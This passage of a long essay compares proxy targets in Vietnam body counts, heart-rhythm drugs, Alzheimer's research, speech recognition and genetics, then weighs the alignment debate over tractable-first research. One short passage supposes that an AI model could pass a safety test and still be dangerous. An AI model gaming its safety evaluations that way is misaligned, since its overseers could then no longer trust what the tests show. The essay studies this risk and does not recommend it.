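According to Askonas, the damage occurred in the field, where officers usually commanded for six or twelve months. That was too short to show progress in building up local government, but long enough to raise a body count. During Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. That is nearly 15 dead for each weapon, which suggests that many of the dead had been unarmed. The division's commander won a promotion. Moïse describes the same problem at sea, in an almost literal case of the streetlight effect. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing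 boats they searched, so crews went where boats were crowded together rather than where they were most likely to find enemy activity.

The larger mistake at headquarters was about the enemy. Askonas thinks US commanders greatly underestimated the losses North Vietnam would accept and its ability to limit them by avoiding battle. He presents this as visible with hindsight, but some people saw it at the time. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, told him that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore keep its losses at a level it could bear. Enthoven based this on records of firefights.

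Commanders also suppressed better numbers. In 1967 the official estimate of enemy strength was 297,000, while the lowest figures military analysts could defend were well over 400,000. General William Westmoreland, the US commander, blocked an upward revision because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. On the day the Tet Offensive began in January 1968, headquarters listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July it admitted there had been 93,501 on that day. Moïse thinks honest figures might have led people to take warnings of the attack more seriously.

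Yankelovich's account of the McNamara fallacy partly fits the Vietnam case. Headquarters gave arbitrary numbers to some things it couldn't easily measure. Its estimate of the communists' political organization stayed at exactly 39,175 from January 1966 until October 1967, and in Moïse's view such figures "did not really deserve even to be called guesses". The charge that headquarters ignored everything else fits less well, because it collected more than 180 metrics, including monthly ratings of who controlled each of almost 12,000 hamlets. McNamara's early optimism didn't come from trusting statistics too much either. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of figures he relied on to show that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it didn't happen again, but by December he agreed with the bureau.

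Blaming the body count for losing the war assumes that commanders with a better measure would have won it. The hamlet ratings offer a partial test. They measured something closer to the target, and Moïse considers them probably more realistic than the body count, although officers inflated them too. The share of hamlets under reasonable government control rose from about 45% in January 1968 to about 81% two years later, though the government had a really firm hold on fewer than 4%. South Vietnam still fell in 1975, to a conventional invasion. The generals Kinnard surveyed also disagreed about whether search-and-destroy, the strategy behind the body count, was wrong. According to HistoryNet, 38% called the operations sound, 26% said they were sound only at first, and 32% said they were not sound.

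### The heart drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats. Studies found that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Companies had drugs that suppressed the beats, and doctors inferred that these drugs would save lives. They could test a drug's effect on heartbeats with about 100 patients, but needed far more to detect an effect on deaths.

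*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design and first results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which counted deaths. The investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They tried up to three drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats, and succeeded with 1,727 people. They then randomly assigned these people to take either the drug that had worked or a placebo. Because a drug had improved the proxy in everyone being compared, the trial could test whether improving it reduced deaths.

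Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. They kept testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, but ended that early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

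Researchers discovered the error by running a trial on the target, deaths, but some people had doubted the proxy, extra heartbeats, much earlier. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites a 1983 systematic review that found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. Bernard Lown, a leading cardiologist who believed that extra beats could set off sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts this and other evidence collected by the philosopher Bennett Holman. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies held a joint conference to decide whether companies would have to show an effect on deaths before selling the drugs. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led it had support from several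 companies and prevented critical discussion of the proxy. The FDA agreed to accept fewer extra beats as evidence, although several of its members said that this didn't guarantee a benefit to patients. The proxy was therefore convenient both for researchers and for companies that wanted cheaper trials.

A smaller trial had produced an alarming result in 1980. John Hampton, a British heart specialist, described it in 2015 for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical trials. His team gave the drug lorcainide or a placebo to 95 people within an hour of their arrival at a coronary care unit. The drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but nine of the 48 people who took it died, compared with one of the 47 who took the placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time. Hampton's team assumed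 it was chance because they had planned the trial to measure heart rhythms, the overall death rate was about what they expected, and they were used to odd results from small trials. Several journals rejected the paper, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

With hindsight the 1980 trial looks like a clear warning. Hampton thinks the drug probably did cause the extra deaths, but says that nobody can know. He also admits to a less excusable mistake. His team had been studying beta blockers, another type of heart drug, but lost interest when it found that they had little effect on heart rhythm after a heart attack. A Norwegian trial reported in 1981 that one of them, timolol, reduced deaths. Using heart rhythm as a proxy had led the team away from drugs that worked, and lists of harmful treatments tend to leave out this kind of mistake.

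### Where the 56,000 deaths came from

Freedman's (2010) Discover magazine article, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, helped make the heart drugs famous as a streetlight failure by telling their story alongside the joke about the drunk. Freedman wrote that the drugs had been killing about 56,000 heart-attack patients a year, and that patients who took them were "one-third as likely to pull through". The second claim greatly overstates the difference CAST found, where about 92% of patients on the drugs survived, compared with 97% of those on placebo. Freedman may have confused the chance of surviving with the chance of dying.

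Freedman gave no source for the 56,000 deaths. The figure probably came from the journalist Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which blamed the drugs for more than 50,000 deaths, but over two years. *Testing Treatments* mentions an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year, and says the drugs were killing more Americans annually than had died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Moïse puts American combat deaths in that war at 47,322, so the comparison is true only if the drugs killed more than that each year, which would be close to Freedman's figure.

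A rough calculation gives a figure much lower than 56,000. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when CAST's results came out. In the trial, the drugs caused about 4.6 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months, or roughly 5.6 a year. At that rate, 200,000 users would have had about 11,000 extra deaths a year, and it would take about a million users to reach 56,000. Moore was writing about a larger group of drugs, but CAST didn't test most of them.

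Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics by comparing drug sales with deaths from coronary artery disease between 1982 and 1991. The death rate fell steadily, with no increase when sales of the new drugs rose and no sudden drop when sales collapsed after CAST. They concluded that the data ruled out even 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. Other influences on the national death rate could have hidden a moderate rise, and the national data don't weaken CAST's finding about the patients it studied. Nobody knows the true toll, but 56,000 a year is almost certainly much too high.

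Some doctors have also applied the trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review published in 2026, accepts that CAST justified a warning for people who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly. But it criticizes extending the result to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial did not study. If that extension is risky, extending the result to AI research is much riskier.

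### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is harder to classify because its reputation has changed several times. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that a buildup of amyloid beta, a protein fragment, triggers the disease and leads to tangles of another protein, tau, as well as nerve cell death and dementia. Drug developers could then use the amount of amyloid in the brain as a proxy target.

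Alzheimer's researchers had genetic evidence for focusing on amyloid, and convenience wasn't their main reason for choosing it. Scientists had found families in which a mutation in the gene for amyloid's parent protein caused Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of that gene, also develop amyloid plaques unusually early. But autopsy studies in the late 1980s and early 1990s gave specific reasons for doubt. They found that the severity of dementia matched the number of tangles better than the number of plaques, and that some old people had died with many plaques and clear minds.

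In 1999 the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease looked very promising, because a vaccine had cleared plaques in mice. By 2008 it looked doubtful, because a follow-up of an early trial of a similar vaccine in people had found two patients who declined into severe dementia despite having almost no plaques left when they died. Large trials of two antibodies against amyloid, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in 2012. Solanezumab failed again in 2016, and verubecestat, which sharply reduced amyloid production, failed soon afterward. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of another antibody, aducanumab, after an interim analysis predicted failure. Anyone listing streetlight failures that spring would have had good reason to include amyloid.

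Biogen then reanalyzed its data and argued that one of the two trials had succeeded. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it removed plaques, against the advice of its outside experts, who thought Biogen hadn't shown that the drug helped patients. This closely resembled the mistake with the heart drugs, since the FDA again accepted a change in the proxy before anyone had established how the drug affected the target. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

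By then, two other antibodies had slowed the disease in trials that measured patients' abilities directly. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, published in 2022, those taking lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on placebo. In 2023 a trial of donanemab with 1,736 people found a difference of 0.7 points on the same scale, or 29%. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In 2025 donanemab's maker, Eli Lilly, reported that the benefit had kept growing over three years, but this evidence is weaker because the untreated patients used for comparison came from a separate study.

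Lecanemab and donanemab removed far more plaque than most of the drugs that failed, so defenders of the amyloid hypothesis can argue that the earlier trials may have been poor tests of it. Critics can reply that the benefit is small enough that many families might not notice it, and that patients keep getting worse after most of their amyloid has gone. Both are right about the evidence. The program succeeded after about 30 years if the target was any drug that slows the disease, but it hasn't yet succeeded if the target was to stop it. A fair count would have to fix the target and the deadline before looking at the results, because otherwise the person counting could pick the ones that give the verdict they prefer.

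The amyloid hypothesis and the main genetic evidence for it were more than a decade old when a well-known paper about one form of amyloid appeared in 2006. Nature retracted that paper in 2024 because of manipulated images, but the retraction doesn't support the claim, common in popular accounts, that the field rested on fraud.

### What people could have foreseen

The critics deserve the most credit in the case of the heart drugs. By the mid-1980s, doctors knew that timolol saved lives without much effect on heart rhythm, and that a review of the drugs that did suppress extra beats had found no fall in deaths. They also knew that these drugs could make heart rhythms worse, a risk later stated on the labels. This was enough to show that the proxy, suppressing extra beats, needed to be tested against deaths before doctors prescribed the drugs widely, but not enough to predict that the drugs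 would more than double the death rate. Maloney reports that the result surprised even the board monitoring the trial.

In Vietnam, officers knew at the time that many body counts were false, and Enthoven explained in 1967 why killing more of the enemy might not bring victory closer. People could therefore have foreseen that body counts would be misleading. It is much less clear that anyone could have foreseen them causing a defeat, because historians still can't separate their effect from everything else that went wrong.

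The failure of the amyloid program looked obvious in 2019 only because trials had just failed. In 1992 a well-informed scientist could have pointed to the autopsies or to the genes, but neither settled the matter. The Bombay government's 1877 prediction about cobras was as confident as any of these warnings, and nobody has found evidence that it came true. People rarely keep lists of false alarms about proxies, so searching famous failures for early warnings will make critics look more reliable than they are.

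The warnings that held up best identified a specific, checkable way for the proxy to improve while the target did not. Enthoven looked at who started the fighting, and CAST's investigators counted deaths. A critic of prosaic alignment could likewise name a specific safety test and explain how a model could pass it and still be dangerous. The heart drugs also support the critics for a reason unrelated to how often proxies fail. Cardiologists found their mistake because they could count deaths in a trial and stop it. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that nobody can safely measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, alignment researchers may not have a trial like that.

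## Which research programs succeeded by starting with what was tractable?

A list of tractable-first programs that succeeded has the same fault as a list of failures if the cases were chosen by how they turned out. A better rule is to look for fields where a credible critic said, before anyone knew the outcome, that researchers were working on what was easy and missing what mattered. Such criticism is evidence that the proxy already looked convenient at the time. John Pierce made this complaint about speech recognition, Noam Chomsky about statistical models of language, and Hubert Dreyfus about early artificial intelligence. All three were at least partly wrong, but geneticists who said something similar about candidate-gene studies were right.

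These cases show which parts of the criticism were right, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often such critics are mistaken. Three of them come from neighboring fields, and people may remember Pierce because his confident dismissal turned out to be wrong, which makes a good story.

### Pierce and speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America; Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. He thought speech recognition drew money through glamour, as schemes for curing cancer or going to the moon did. He wrote that most of its researchers behaved "like mad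 inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did little and taught nobody anything certain. He argued that a machine could not transcribe speech in general unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker, because people guess much of what they hear.

Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, discusses another of Pierce's objections that is closer to the charge of streetlighting. Pierce called pattern matching an artful deception and warned that it was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science". He expected the easy approach to look good in the short run but distract people from learning how speech works.

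The letter had large effects. Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay named after the letter, that Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research until a visiting researcher from the Japanese company NTT restarted it some years later. According to Liberman, most other American groups either left the field or kept to very small problems, such as recognizing a few separate words from one speaker.

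IBM went ahead in 1972, for a reason that had little to do with the importance of speech. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for everyone, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing power. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated speech as a message that had passed through such a channel. Given a recorded sound A, its system searched for the string of words W that maximized

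P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the chance that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the chance that anyone would say those words at all. A linguist in the group promised to write "a little grammar" to supply the second factor, but never did. So the group counted words instead. It estimated the chance of each word from the two words before it, using the frequencies of three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a collection of text. Many perfectly good sequences never occur in any given collection, and a raw count would treat them as impossible, so the group blended three estimates:

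P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) ≈ λ₃·f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂·f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁·f(w₃).

Here f is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. If the text never contains "purple diesel invoice", the model can still use the frequency of "diesel invoice", or of "invoice" alone.

A trigram model uses no information about meaning or about anything said more than two words earlier. Jelinek's favorite adjective for such models was "moronic", according to Liberman (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*. His group was "sure" that a grammar would do better, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand to build one. By then its trigram system had met a 1984 deadline for recognizing a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, although speakers had to pause between words and each had to train the system on their own voice.

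Improvements then accumulated for decades. In 2010, Liberman wrote that speech recognition and machine translation had become workable in many applications "without any major breakthroughs". Pierce was wrong about the outcome but right that the research of the 1960s taught people very little. Jelinek's group fixed this by comparing rival methods on the same recordings with a score chosen in advance. In 1986 the US defense research agency DARPA adopted the practice for a new speech program, partly to reassure skeptics that the program would avoid glamour and deceit. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel like they were back in kindergarten.

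Whether the program reached its target depends on what the target was. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, distinguished transcribing speech from understanding it, and called transcription "arguably impossible to achieve without some ability to understand the message". According to the paper, most speech researchers would probably admit, if pressed, that understanding was central, even though their laboratory work lay elsewhere. Pierce, who had also worked at Bell Labs, had made the same streetlight complaint in his letter twenty years earlier, and it still accurately described what researchers were doing. But transcription turned out to be useful by itself, and much less dependent on understanding than the paper supposed.

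### Chomsky and the counting of words

Chomsky argued in 1957 that counting words was the wrong way to study grammar. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Neither string had occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model must rule out both equally, although only the first is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this claim with a model trained on newspaper text, which assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher. The model grouped words that are used in similar ways, so it could estimate probabilities for sequences that weren't in its training text.

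Chomsky's other objection was a proof that still stands. English grammar lets speakers put one clause inside another, as in "The man who said that it would rain is arriving today", any number of times. Chomsky showed that a machine with fixed memory can't handle this unlimited nesting. A trigram model fails much sooner, whenever two words that must agree are more than two places apart.

Kenneth Church was one of the researchers who went ahead despite Chomsky's proof. He writes that his field had been "banging its head" on problems such as long-distance dependencies, so around 1990 he and his colleagues turned to simpler tasks, such as labeling each word in a text as a noun, a verb or something else. He calls this picking "low hanging fruit" and acknowledges they knew it would not solve the whole problem. They found that common, short-distance patterns mattered more in practice than rare,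 long-distance ones, and that attempts to handle the rare ones usually broke more sentences than they fixed. Chomsky had proved that such models had a limit, but they turned out to be able to do a great deal within it.

Few experts predicted this. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore says he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful". He began to change his mind about five years later. Church thinks he and his colleagues won too completely, and in 2011 warned that the easy gains would run out. He suggested that the 2010s might see a return to theory, and advised the next generation to take Chomsky and Pierce more seriously.

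He was right that researchers would have to go beyond short sequences of words. But they did it with large neural networks, which learn long-distance patterns from data, and used hardly any linguistic theory. Neural networks had survived a similar criticism. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that the simplest kind, with a single layer of adjustable connections, can't compute even "one or the other but not both". Extra layers remove that limit. Yet Minsky and Papert reissued the book almost unchanged in 1988, because they thought little important had happened since.

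Critics in 1990 were right if they said that counting three-word sequences would not lead directly to a machine that could use language well. The program succeeded because its members were willing to replace these trigram models while keeping the task and the tests.

### Dreyfus and the tree

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by the philosopher Dreyfus (1965). Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He thought each branch of AI had succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stagnated. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years and had mostly learned how complicated language is. A chess program by Allen Newell, Cliff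 Shaw and Herbert Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

Dreyfus mainly pointed to Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. He noted that one celebrated computer proof, of a basic fact about triangles, was already in the work of Pappus, from around the year 300. Dreyfus was right about the deadlines. Computers did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and it took them decades longer to prove important theorems. But he was wrong that the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers came to do many of these things, although with programs that learn from data and are very different from the ones he criticized.

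It is also unclear which kind of research program Dreyfus was criticizing. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing one of his later books in The New York Review of Books, wrote that AI researchers had given up "frontal assaults" and had begun to accumulate know-how more cautiously. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, describes the field's early researchers as scientists who wanted a working theory of cognition and did not get one. On these accounts, early AI started with the hard part. Dreyfus saw people climbing a tree because they tested their theories on puzzles and board games. Both descriptions are accurate, because the researchers tested an ambitious theory on easy problems.

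His own evidence suggests that the ambitious part was the weaker one. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Hao Wang's program, which used no such rules, proved all 52 in less than five minutes. The best checkers program of the time didn't try to imitate human thinking either. Someone tallying research programs could therefore count early AI as a failure of either the tractable-first approach or its rival, and would have to decide which before seeing the totals.

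### Candidate genes

Critics of candidate-gene studies made a similar charge, and later evidence supported them. In the 1990s researchers could not afford to search the whole genome of thousands of people for variants linked to a disease. Instead they picked a gene they already knew about that had a plausible role, such as one that affects the brain chemical serotonin, and compared versions of it in as many patients and healthy people as they could afford to test, perhaps a few hundred.

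In *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002), Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues examined 166 reported links between a common genetic variant and a disease, each tested at least three times. Only six had replicated consistently. The most famous such result in psychiatry appeared a year later, when Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that a variant of a serotonin gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of further studies followed. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression, using samples of up to 443,264 people, and found that as a group they were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

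The critics were right about the proxy, but the approach that replaced it did not start with the hard part, a theory of how the brain produces depression. Geneticists waited for cheaper technology, then tested variants across the whole genome in very large samples and required much stronger evidence for each one. This method assumes less about biology than the candidate-gene approach did, and by 2019 it had linked 102 variants to depression.

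Speech recognition may have succeeded where candidate-gene research failed because its failures were easier to detect. After 1986, every speech group in DARPA's program had to run its system on the same recordings, so ideas that didn't work scored poorly. Candidate-gene teams usually chose their own genes and patients, and often their own definition of the disease, and could publish whatever looked positive. Four cases are too few to establish this explanation, but it is a reason to ask how quickly a field would notice that a proxy had failed, as well as how convenient the proxy is.

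### Gao, Wentworth and the language models

A favorite example among alignment researchers is research on making AI more capable. Leo Gao used it in his reply to Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had some sympathy with the charge of streetlighting but thought Wentworth was wrong to conclude that the whole field had gone astray. Many language and vision researchers used to insist that neural networks were shallow pattern matchers that had learned only the surface of language, so larger ones would bring nobody closer to real intelligence. Gao thinks they were right that the networks were shallow, and that this remains partly true, but wrong to infer that no progress had occurred. He argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look at first like an attack on the hard part.

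He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a major machine-learning conference contribute nothing toward human-level AI. But a field can advance fast even when most of its work is worthless, so a critic can't dismiss all of it by pointing to the worthless papers and the incentives behind them.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the most successful ideas, the ones that attract people and money, are the bad ones. His test for useful work is whether it is general enough to stay relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem, by which time several other things will have changed unpredictably. He thinks prosaic alignment fails this test.

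Gao answered that the popular ideas in capabilities research had been the wrong ones too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. The paper showing how predictably such models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it came out, and even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. Gao recalled that when GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns, nobody could tell whether this was a first step toward general intelligence or just an amusing trick.

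Trigrams show how hard Wentworth's test is to apply in advance. If someone had asked in 1980 whether trigram counts would still matter once machines could use language, the right answer would have been no, because neural networks later replaced them. But Jelinek's group also gave the field the term "language model" and perplexity, a measure of how hard it is to predict the next word. GPT-2 learned by the same task, predicting the next piece of text from what came before, and OpenAI reported its perplexity. The task outlasted the model, but few people in 1980 would have thought to judge them separately. Someone assessing a safety test today has the same difficulty, because the way of building the test may survive after the test itself becomes obsolete.

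The exchange ended in partial agreement about interpretability research. Wentworth said this research could plausibly handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be, but he doesn't count it as prosaic alignment. Gao then named four other lines of work he thought promising, including building models with deliberate flaws and finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than people, apart from one theoretical strand of research on how networks generalize. A critic who excludes the promising parts of a field before judging it will find the rest disappointing, so any historical comparison needs a definition of "prosaic" that both sides accept beforehand.

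CapResearcher, writing on LessWrong, made a simpler version of Gao's argument. ChatGPT was a refined GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2, which built on a chain of modest changes to earlier networks. Together, these steps led by 2025 to systems that had seemed impossible in 2014. CapResearcher admitted that alignment may differ, because researchers are unlikely to stumble on a method that works for superintelligent AI before they stumble on superintelligent AI. He would continue anyway because, if the hard parts need insights far beyond anyone's reach, people can only start at the beginning of the chain, without knowing which link comes first. But he traced his chain backward from a known success, and a researcher working when GPT-2 was new would have seen hundreds of other modest improvements that led nowhere.

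The case for language models as a successful precedent has become much stronger since these exchanges. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The early models were a first step toward machines that reason, but later developers added training methods that GPT-2 lacked, including practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

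This precedent may apply only where answers can be checked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. In mathematics the proxy is nearly identical to the target, because a proof that passes a computer check is valid. However, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

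### The defense of starting in the light

Scientists have long defended working on what is tractable. Crossley, a molecular biologist, quotes the Nobel laureate Peter Medawar, who called science "the art of the soluble" and held that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve". Crossley adds that the drunk in the joke wants a particular set of keys, while a scientist exploring the unknown can be glad to find anything useful, including a flashlight for searching the park. His example is CRISPR gene editing, which came from researchers who kept studying bacteria after most of their colleagues had moved on to mice and humans.

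Medawar held that a problem should be soluble and also the most important of the soluble ones, and the drunk meets only the first condition. Crossley's defense works best for science as a whole, where somebody will eventually find a use for most discoveries. Alignment researchers are closer to the drunk, because they need a solution to one particular problem, and a useful discovery about something else would not replace it.

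The blog post *In Defense of the Streetlight* argues that working on a tractable problem can teach researchers how to build the tools they need for a harder one. The physicist who wrote it spends most of his time on a theory that he knows can't describe the real world. He supposes that the drunk needs night-vision goggles to search the park. If the drunk assembled them in the dark, he would lose the screws. If he builds them under the streetlight, they may not work well enough in the park, but he will know how to build goggles and can adjust them. The physicist admits that scientists sometimes fool themselves into thinking they can solve an easy problem in place of the hard one.

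In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, advised researchers to start under the streetlight and then push into the shadows. He retold Freedman's story of the heart drugs but drew a different lesson from it, that researchers can't avoid proxies and go wrong when they fail to say clearly that they are using one. His main example was GiveWell, an organization that looks for effective charities. It began with global health because the evidence there was clearest, although its co-founder Holden Karnofsky suspected that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Even in global health, GiveWell found five errors in a widely used estimate of the cost of improving health by treating children for worms. The corrected cost was about 100 times higher. Muehlhauser thought GiveWell learned how to evaluate evidence in global health before it moved on to harder subjects.

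The advice has two parts, and it is easy to follow only the first. One reader asked Muehlhauser what would stop a researcher from breaking a hard question into easier ones, enjoying those, earning a reputation for them and never returning to the hard one. Wentworth's Carol does almost exactly this. Wei Dai, known for work on decision theory, raised the related worry that philosophers had argued for too long over neat puzzles, writing dozens of papers on a single one, when they could have made more progress by looking for one idea that solved many puzzles together. Another researcher replied that the puzzles had at least given Dai a list of things his own theory had to explain.

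### Programs that began with the hard part

A fair judgment also needs to consider programs that started with the hard part. Speech research allows a rare comparison of the two approaches on nearly the same target. In 1971 the US defense research agency began a six-year project on understanding speech. Several universities and companies took part, with linguists as consultants, and most of the teams relied on templates and hand-written rules. At the end the agency declared success because the project had "met its goals", although the goals were modest. Jelinek put the perplexity of its test sentences at 2, meaning that recognizing each word was about as hard as choosing between two equally likely words. IBM's first task had a perplexity of about 7. Jelinek also judged that the project's best system was the one that used statistics much as IBM did. He was a competitor and hardly neutral, but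 Church also lists the agency's frustration with speech understanding among the causes of the funding cuts of the 1970s.

Church describes a similar pair of approaches in speech synthesis. Engineers who spliced together recordings of real speech generally got better results sooner than those who tried to model how the throat and mouth produce sound. Church nevertheless has considerable sympathy for the modelers, because he thinks people are more likely to answer big scientific questions by addressing them directly. On that view, the splicers succeeded only at building a product.

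Advocates of the hard-part-first approach usually cite much greater successes. When a critic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for an elegant theory, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked whether people would have said the same about physics before Newton, life before Darwin, or mathematical thinking before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody could have imagined them beforehand, so a subject may look messy only because nobody understands it yet. He acknowledged that this doesn't hold for every field.

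When Ngo used Darwin, Einstein and Turing as models in an earlier discussion, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that an insight that looks clean and powerful once the full theory exists may have been less compelling when its author first had it. Ngo agreed that these insights needed a lot of further work, which took Darwin decades. Shimi was describing hindsight bias about successes. A funder choosing in 1840 between Darwin and a gifted naturalist with a mistaken theory would have found their notebooks hard to tell apart.

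These men may not have started with the hard part. Muehlhauser's essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who recommends replacing an unanswerable question with an answerable one that captures part of it. Aaronson's examples of this method include natural selection, special relativity and the theory of computation, so both camps cite Darwin, Einstein and Turing as models. Darwin spent eight years classifying barnacles. Einstein dealt with steady motion in 1905 and took another ten years to include gravity. Turing approached the question of what can be computed by imagining a clerk with a pencil and a strip of paper.

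Examples from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, support the opposite conclusion. In 2017 he argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before the science of flight. But both LeCun's list and Ngo's include only survivors, omitting the machines that never worked and the elegant theories that were false, respectively.

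Some of the missing failures come from the heroes' own careers. Newton spent decades on alchemy and wrote around a million words about it. In 1868 Darwin proposed an incorrect theory of heredity in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Einstein spent about 30 years, until his death in 1955, looking for a unified field theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism. He was probably the best-qualified person alive for this work, had great freedom and went directly for what he saw as the central problem. He failed, partly because he was missing essential facts. Physicists later unified electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, but they had barely begun to describe that force when he started, and they learned about it from decades of particle experiments. These examples are also selected, but they hold talent constant, and talent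 is the usual explanation for why a few people succeed with the hard part.

The closest precedent for alignment is MIRI's research on agent foundations, which sought a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, handle uncertainty about logic and keep its goals while modifying itself. It produced some admired mathematics, including a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved statements, but no way to align an AI. In 2024 MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. One contributor to the early results now calls the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems people are building. Defenders of agent foundations reply that only a handful of people worked on it, compared with the many thousands who have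 improved neural networks, so its failure to deliver is weak evidence against the approach.

Critics of the hard-part-first approach would count MIRI's best-known hard-part-first program as a failure. But in 2013 Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, used it as his second example of starting under the streetlight. MIRI wanted to know how an AI could keep its purpose through repeated changes to itself. Nobody could answer that, so by his account its researchers began with a tractable proxy, a precise puzzle about whether a formal system can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

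## How often do proxies fail when every case is counted?

The cases so far became well known because something memorable happened in them. Researchers have also built collections that include every case meeting a fixed rule, so obscure failures and successes count as much as famous ones. Data on the genetics of thousands of diseases show when searching under the streetlight does harm. The list of cancer drugs that the FDA approved based on a proxy comes closer to giving a failure rate.

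### Why a decent option can stop the search

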